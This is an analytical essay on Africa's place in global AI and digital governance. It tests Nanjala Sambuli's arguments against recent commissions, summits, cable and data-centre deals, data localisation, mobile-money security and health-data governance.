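The International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva on 2 July 2026. Sambuli has no known statement on it, so the judgements here are an application of her five challenges and not her own views. The facts come mainly from Munga (2026), a colleague of hers at the Carnegie Endowment, in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*

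The Commission does better on membership than the forums Sambuli described. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is a co-chair. The 40 members include the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, which gives Africa the largest group of policymakers. But the small firms and local groups that Sambuli wanted to hear from seem to be missing. Munga describes the Commission as made up of governments, businesses and international organisations, and mentions no civil society group. The African-owned company she names, MTN, is a large telecoms company.

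The Commission also makes it harder for small delegations to keep up. The Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and an older UN process on the information society also met in Geneva that July, with similar agendas. Holding the meetings in one city saves money on flights, but a delegation of two still cannot cover all four properly.

It is unclear who funds the Commission, and Sambuli's questions about funders are quite relevant to it. Munga hopes its corporate members will help raise private money for African infrastructure, which is underfunded by $68 billion to $100 billion a year. Two of those members, Vodafone and Orange, have large operations on the continent. They know what it takes to build a network there, but they could also profit from the projects the Commission recommends. Outsiders could judge the Commission's advice if it published its funders and its members' commercial interests.

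This advisory body's task is to identify "pathways" to trust, responsible innovation and greater human capability, but no government has to follow them. Its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, had a mixed record. Over 15 years it issued more than 70 recommendations and helped start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. But it could not make governments or companies complete the work, and when it ended in 2025 it had missed several targets, including getting everyone online. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

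Munga suggests how the Commission could fit with multilateral governance. The General Assembly resolution that set up the Scientific Panel encourages UN agencies to use the Panel's findings when they help countries build capacity. The Commission could turn those findings into practical steps, while states would keep the power to make rules. This is a more definite division of labour than Sambuli offered in 2021, but it would still depend on governments choosing to act.

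### Attendance and outcomes at the AI summits

A broader test of her argument is the series of government summits on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that governments had gradually opened the summits to more people without giving those people much influence. The 2025 Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, but their effect varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

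The New Delhi summit went further in February 2026. It was the first of these summits in the Global South, and the public could attend. Organisers put civil society sessions on the main programme. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration, which covers access to AI resources and support for locally relevant innovation. But the organisers excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. The declaration does not address human rights, its commitments are voluntary, and nobody is assigned to track them.

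Hickok and her co-authors call this a "participation paradox" because civil society groups get more invitations to speak but stay largely outside the meetings where officials set agendas and make decisions. The co-authors have a stake in the complaint, since they work for organisations that seek a larger part in these meetings and they held their own event in New Delhi. However, the closed session and the missing tracking system are matters of fact.

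Attendance has clearly widened, but there is little evidence that African participants in particular have affected outcomes. The agenda did change at New Delhi, where the themes overlapped with the priorities in the African Union's AI strategy, which include building capability and attracting investment. But India hosted the summit and had its own reasons to choose those themes, and there is no evidence that an African delegation secured any particular clause.

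African governments had more control over a separate summit in Kigali in April 2025. It produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which set priorities such as skills, data and computing power and planned a $60 billion fund for infrastructure. According to Munga, the fund had not yet started by July 2026. African leaders wrote this agenda themselves but still lacked the money to carry it out, which shows a limit to what better representation can achieve.

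### The case for many forums

Sambuli treats the number of initiatives as a burden, but Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) see it as an advantage. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they argue that AI changes too fast, and in too many ways, for one central body to govern it. They prefer a network of governments, standards bodies, companies and experts in which different groups work on different problems at the same time.

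Their model is the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Likewise, if one forum stalls, another can carry on. Overlapping efforts also serve as natural experiments, some of which will succeed and some fail. They add that rivalry between the United States and China limits what a body that includes every country can agree on, while smaller groups of like-minded countries can go further. The American vote against the UN's Scientific Panel a year later supports this point, since a single forum would be badly exposed to a veto or walkout by its most powerful member.

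Inclusion can also be a reason to decentralise. Danit Gal, a technology researcher who spoke at the 2021 Congress, wanted many initiatives to coexist so that Western norms would not be mistaken for international ones. A single forum would be cheaper for a poor country to attend, but if a few rich countries dominated it, the poor country would have no alternative forum.

The comparison with the internet fails because rerouting data takes almost no effort, while an official in Lomé who follows a second forum has less time for the first. Duplication makes the whole system more resilient, but the participants with the smallest staffs find it hardest to keep up with. Failed experiments are also harder on them. A large technology company can send people to ten forums and lose little if eight achieve nothing, but a local charity that joins one of those eight may have wasted its year.

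The Brookings authors partly accept this. They want governments, companies and civil society from poorer countries to have wider access to standards bodies, because this would make the standards more legitimate and better suited to different needs. They also concede that AI raises a much broader range of public questions than the technical running of the internet did. Their case for speed and experiment is strong where the work is technical or the risks are new. Sambuli gives no reason to think that one central body would do that work better, and she herself thinks both models are needed.

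But taking part costs money, as she points out, so a decentralised system will leave out many of the same people unless someone pays for them to participate. Travel grants would help a little. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do more by following several forums on behalf of many countries, and forums could share calendars and accept the same written submission. A joint African position, though, can hide disagreements between governments and leave out people whom none of those governments represents.

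## What does she want African governments and technology companies to do?

Sambuli blames outsiders for only part of Africa's weak position in technology. In *Africa is a strategic techno-geopolitical theatre* (Sambuli, 2022), she warns that foreign powers are competing for influence over the continent's digital systems, but she also accuses African governments of using digital policy to control their own people. She wrote the essay in June 2022 for a series on how the war in Ukraine was affecting African countries.

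### Who owns the cables

Africa was the world's least connected region, and so the biggest market that technology companies had yet to win. China was offering help through its Digital Silk Road, the United States through Build Back Better World and the European Union through Global Gateway. The EU was also drawing on its experience with its own digital single market to support the African Union's plan for one. India was promoting India Stack, its software for digital identity and payments, as a template. Sambuli worries that all this help could divide the continent into technological spheres of influence. The worry is reasonable, because a country that builds its identity system on one foreign design will find it expensive to change later.

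Companies were also building the infrastructure. Google's Equiano cable was to run more than 12,000 kilometres around West Africa, and the 2Africa cable, backed by Meta, was to land in 15 African countries. Sambuli thought Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, could come to dominate the data centres and cloud services behind government websites and phone networks.

Sambuli cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that such companies make political decisions on their own. Google and Meta said they were limiting Russian state propaganda, though she points out that they had earned advertising money from it until then. Meta also made an exception to its hate speech rules so that users in some countries could post violent statements about Russian officials. She objects mainly to the companies taking a side without answering to governments or civil society outside the West, and less to which side they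 took.

She thinks more is at stake when one company owns both the platform and the cable. People can move to another service if a platform closes their account or leaves their country, but a cable also carries the traffic of banks, hospitals and rival platforms. Such a company could use the connection as leverage in a dispute about posts, and a government that needed the cable might hesitate to fine the platform.

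Sambuli is warning about what could happen. She cites no case in which Google or Meta cut a cable's capacity for political reasons, and the restrictions in Russia applied to services. The danger is smaller where several cables with different owners serve the same country. She wants governments to examine the terms more closely, not to refuse the cables, which the continent needs to close its digital divides.

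### Why control over citizens is not sovereignty

Sambuli is just as critical of African governments. She objects to their taxes on digital transactions, cybersecurity laws that punish people for offences such as "insulting" a president, and internet shutdowns.

She argues that these policies distract governments from digital sovereignty, which is a country's ability to decide how the infrastructure, data and services it depends on are run. Blocking an app stops citizens from using it but doesn't give the country new cables, more engineers or better contracts. When the block ends, the country usually depends on the same company as before. Jailing people for rude posts likewise doesn't protect infrastructure such as power stations from hacking.

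Nigeria is a difficult case for her. The government blocked Twitter for seven months, starting in 2021, and lifted the ban after the company promised to open an office there, pay tax and work with the security services. The ban did change how a foreign service operated, which is part of sovereignty. But it also hurt ordinary Nigerians, and cooperation with security agencies could give the state more power over its critics. A tax claim or a fine would have put pressure on Twitter without silencing its users, though a company with no office in the country might have ignored it.

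Her objection to transaction taxes is partly economic. Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma (2024), in *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*, report that Ghana's efforts to tax electronic transactions and prevent fraud reduced trust in mobile money and made people more reluctant to use it. Governments need revenue, especially to pay for networks, but they can also raise it from technology companies.

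Events in Kenya have since supported her warning about control. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes the June 2024 protests against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday necessities. Protesters built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause. Networks of accounts, many with AI-generated profile photographs, promoted pro-government hashtags, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions from June 2024, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025.

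Foreign suppliers can make this kind of control easier. Sambuli mentions fears that deals with Chinese companies will spread repression, since those companies have worked behind China's "Great Firewall". *Is Africa's Digital Future Being Bargained Away?*, by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, gives the example of Uganda, where China has put more than $110 million into the national data network and critics say such investments enable surveillance. CIPESA adds that China does not coerce every decision and that Western powers also pursue their own interests.

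### Her advice to American companies

In May 2023 Sambuli and Nate Allen, a researcher on African security in Washington, appealed to American technology companies' self-interest in "Why US Tech Giants Need Africa", written for Project Syndicate and republished by IPS Journal. They argued that no other region offered as many new customers, because just over a third of Africa's 1.4 billion people were online and the population could reach 2.5 billion by 2050. But if American companies kept ignoring what Africans needed, they would lose these customers to competitors.

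Price was the simplest example. An iPhone 14 cost $799, nearly half of sub-Saharan Africa's annual economic output per person. Transsion, a Chinese company that made nearly half of Africa's smartphones, sold phones for as little as $20. The comparison works better against Apple than against Google, because Transsion's smartphones run Google's Android software.

Allen and Sambuli also criticised how the companies treated workers. Policymakers feared that the companies were hiring away the best engineers and weakening local firms. Content moderators, many of them in Nairobi, were taking legal action over low wages and the traumatic material they had to view.

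On disinformation, Sambuli and her co-author wrote that Facebook had fuelled violent conflict in Ethiopia and made it easier for extremist groups such as al-Shabaab to grow. They said it had also ignored for years criminals who used it to lure Africans into domestic servitude. They recommended that companies work with African researchers, civil society groups and technology firms, which understand local users better than the companies do.

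Their own evidence casts doubt on the appeal to self-interest. By their account, Facebook acted on the servitude rings only after Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its app store, and Twitter agreed to open an office in Nigeria only after the country banned it. Both companies responded to someone who could cut off their users, after the prospect of future African customers had not been enough. Low incomes also make each new user worth less to advertisers, so a company may well decide that more moderators in Ethiopia aren't worth the money.

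### Should data stay in the country?

Data localisation means requiring that data about a country's people be stored in that country. Allen and Sambuli wrote that African governments, researchers and citizens widely support it, while the big technology companies vehemently oppose it. Allen and Sambuli saw a risk that Africans would keep supplying data to foreign companies and buying the products made from it. But they conceded that localisation is not always cost-effective and that governments could use it to undermine civil rights.

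Their evidence for its benefits came from studies for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet development. The studies' findings match those of *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (Kende, 2020) on internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Without an exchange, a message between two Nairobi offices that use different providers may travel to Europe and back at the providers' expense.

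Between 2012 and 2020, the share of traffic that stayed local rose from about 30% to nearly 70% in both Kenya and Nigeria. By 2020 the main exchanges were saving providers about $6 million a year in Kenya and $40 million in Nigeria. Handing over traffic locally had also cut delays from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 milliseconds.

These gains are real, but they concern traffic, not where companies must store personal data. Much of the growth came from foreign companies storing copies of popular content, such as videos, inside the two countries. Google can keep a copy of a video in Lagos while keeping its records about the viewers elsewhere. The growth also didn't depend on compulsion. Both exchanges dropped a rule that forced members to trade traffic with one another, to attract more networks.

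Kende recommends that African developers host their content locally. Earlier research in Rwanda found that developers saved money by using servers in Europe or the United States, while local internet providers paid more to bring the content back. These findings support making local hosting cheaper much more strongly than they support requiring it by law. The Internet Society's *Internet Way of Networking Use Case* (2020) treats mandatory localisation as a possible threat to innovation and economic growth.

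The human rights objection is more serious. Masinsin and Jahangir (2025) argue in *Data localization* that these laws do more harm than good, especially where the rule of law is weak, because officials can more easily demand data from a server inside their own borders. In Tech Policy Press' *The Human Rights Costs of Data Localization Around the World*, Lillian Nalwoga, a Ugandan digital rights researcher, adds that African countries with localisation policies are also spending billions of dollars on surveillance technology, often without adequate privacy laws. If she is right, localisation can increase the control over citizens that Sambuli criticised in 2022.

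One compromise is to keep only some data in the country. Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya* supports this for sensitive health, financial and government records. Sambuli has not said in any known text which data should stay, but her 2024 paper with Anthony and Sharma lists localisation requirements among the obstacles to cheap cloud services, which small firms could use to improve their security.

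### Cybersecurity and digital finance

That paper brings together the results of CyberFI, a Carnegie project. *Introducing CyberFI* (Sambuli and Grossman, 2022) describes the project as a community of practitioners and researchers working on digital financial inclusion. Africa leads the world in using mobile money, and fraud has grown with it. For example, criminals persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, or send a fake deposit notice and ask for the money back.

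Anthony and colleagues found that Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria arguably had adequate cybersecurity policies but enforced or coordinated them poorly. Regulators concentrated on large banks, although small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of African businesses. In Cameroon, only 16% of the financial technology firms in one survey reported protecting their apps. Nigeria required biometric identification to improve security, but the requirement excluded some vulnerable people, and the systems leaked data.

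They want donors to pay for specialists, software licences and equipment as well as training courses. They also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision and officials see how a proposed rule works before it applies to everyone. The advice is practical, but they repeat an estimate that cybercrime costs Africa about $4 billion a year and reduces its economic output by 10%. These figures can't both be right, because $4 billion is well under 1% of the continent's output.

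### Data solidarity

Sambuli worked on a fuller answer to who should control data as one of 19 members of a commission that the medical journal *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* set up in 2019. The members published their conclusions jointly, so these are the Commission's views, not hers alone. In *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030*, Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues (2021) concluded that digital technology had become a determinant of health. It affects people directly, through diagnosis and medical records, and indirectly, through misinformation, advertising and unequal access to services. They admitted large gaps in the evidence but thought the risks justified taking precautions before researchers filled those gaps.

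The Commission proposed "data solidarity", which means protecting each person's rights while using health data for the public good and sharing the benefits fairly. This differs from relying on individual consent, where each patient decides whether to share a record. Few patients can judge what a hospital or an app maker will do with their data in ten years. One person's choice can also expose others, since a genome reveals facts about relatives.

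Data solidarity also differs from state ownership of data. If a health ministry owned every record, it could study an epidemic quickly, but the police might get the records too. The Commission noted that China's 2017 cybersecurity law gives the government greater power to centralise data, and that data from COVID-19 contact tracing could reach law enforcement agencies.

Under the Commission's proposal, whoever collects the data would have to state the public health goal and show how sharing would help the people concerned and their communities. New institutions would control access. In a data trust, independent trustees decide who may use the data and on what conditions. In a data cooperative, people pool their data voluntarily and control it together. Anyone with a plausible claim of serious harm could seek redress. Consent would still matter, but patients would have other protections, and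 some public health uses could go ahead without consent.

Finding a trustee that people have reason to trust is difficult. The Commission acknowledged that evidence on these institutions was still poor, and some of the proposals it reviewed would make the government the trustee. That would bring back the danger of state control, particularly in a country where the authorities detain critics.

African governments had done little to prepare. The Commission reviewed the digital health strategies of ten African countries with young populations and found that all ten admitted their legal protections were weak. None used solidarity as a framework, though Cameroon and Uganda recognised a need to balance individual and public interests. Foreign donors were partly responsible, because outside consultants often wrote such strategies.

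For cooperation between countries, the Commission preferred Distributed Co-Governance and the Digital Commons, two of the three designs from Sambuli's UN panel, to the third, a stronger Internet Governance Forum. It thought these two would do more to let communities pool data for local use before sharing it more widely. It also wanted governments to agree on fair taxes for internet companies, which would be one alternative to taxing people's mobile payments.

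Sambuli has also co-chaired Transform Health, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *A reflection on the GHF2030 Report*, the coalition welcomed the Commission's work and listed its own aims, including stronger governance of health data for the public good and more money for digital health.

### Can Africa set terms for machines it doesn't own?

AI has made foreign ownership a bigger problem than it was when Sambuli wrote her essay, because advanced models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Africa has nearly 20% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*. Tombe and Kilungu give 2%, but they appear to count data centres, not their capacity. What follows tests Sambuli's position against the infrastructure deals of 2025 and 2026, which she is not known to have discussed.

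African governments now talk about infrastructure much as she wanted. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 calls for African-owned data, computing power and language models. In May 2026, 30 heads of state signed a declaration with France in Nairobi calling for investment in data centres and for African-led ownership of data and AI systems.

The money still comes mostly from private companies and development lenders. Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, announced a $700 million programme in July 2025 to install computers with Nvidia chips across the continent. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, committed $100 million to Raxio, which runs data centres in several African countries. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but talks stalled over finance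 and electricity. It would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, according to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*

SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute, published that article in 2026. Its argument is that "whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else". An owner can raise prices, decide which programs may run and switch off access. On this view, data protection laws and AI strategies give African countries sovereignty on paper while the real decisions are made elsewhere.

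The argument is right about dependence but oversimplifies authority. The European Union regulates American platforms that it doesn't own, and companies obey because they want its customers. African markets are much poorer, so the threat of losing one is weaker, but that is a difference in bargaining power, not ownership. Ownership also has many layers. Cassava has an African founder, but it runs on Nvidia's hardware and counts Nvidia among its shareholders.

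Bargaining can work, mainly before a government signs a contract. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026) describes China, the United States, South Korea and India competing for African markets while African governments try to diversify their suppliers. A government with several offers could demand the right to move its data to another supplier and to have auditors inspect the system. Once its tax office and hospitals depend on one company's cloud, it has much less bargaining power.

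A contract labelled "sovereign" does not guarantee that a country will depend less on foreign suppliers. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, concluded from research in Kenya that digital sovereignty can sometimes deepen dependence. SAIIA cites a Stanford survey that points to one way this happens: most commercial products sold as sovereign AI rely on foreign chips and expertise, even if they keep data in the country. Models that anyone can download can partly reduce this dependence, because a foreign supplier cannot switch off a copy that a country already has, but the country still needs machines to run it on.

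Regional pooling would give African countries more weight as customers and let them share the cost of computers that few could afford alone. South Africa already shares a state-owned high-performance computing centre with its neighbours. The largest economies have a common interest too. Bhattacharya (2026) reports in *Pushing Back from Big Tech* that Africa's four biggest technology economies all admit in their AI strategies that they depend too heavily on American companies. But strict data localisation would make pooling harder. If Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania each required their health records to stay at home, none of them could process those records at a shared centre in another country. Before they could do so, they would need common rules on privacy and police access.

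Governments can regulate AI without owning chips, but they need competent officials to do it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. The department responsible had used AI to help write the policy and had not checked the output. New data centres would not have prevented this mistake, just as new software did not fix Kenya's public finances.

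Regulation also has limits. An African regulator can fine a company that misuses data, but it cannot overrule American export controls or make that company sell chips. Countries need either some capacity of their own or several suppliers to have a secure supply.

Ownership could worsen the problem Sambuli sees at home, since a government can more easily shut down a network it owns. The African Union's strategy calls for independent bodies to investigate abuses of AI, including those by the state. According to Tombe and Kilungu, none existed as of April 2026. Some countries had task forces or councils, but these belonged to the governments they would have to investigate.
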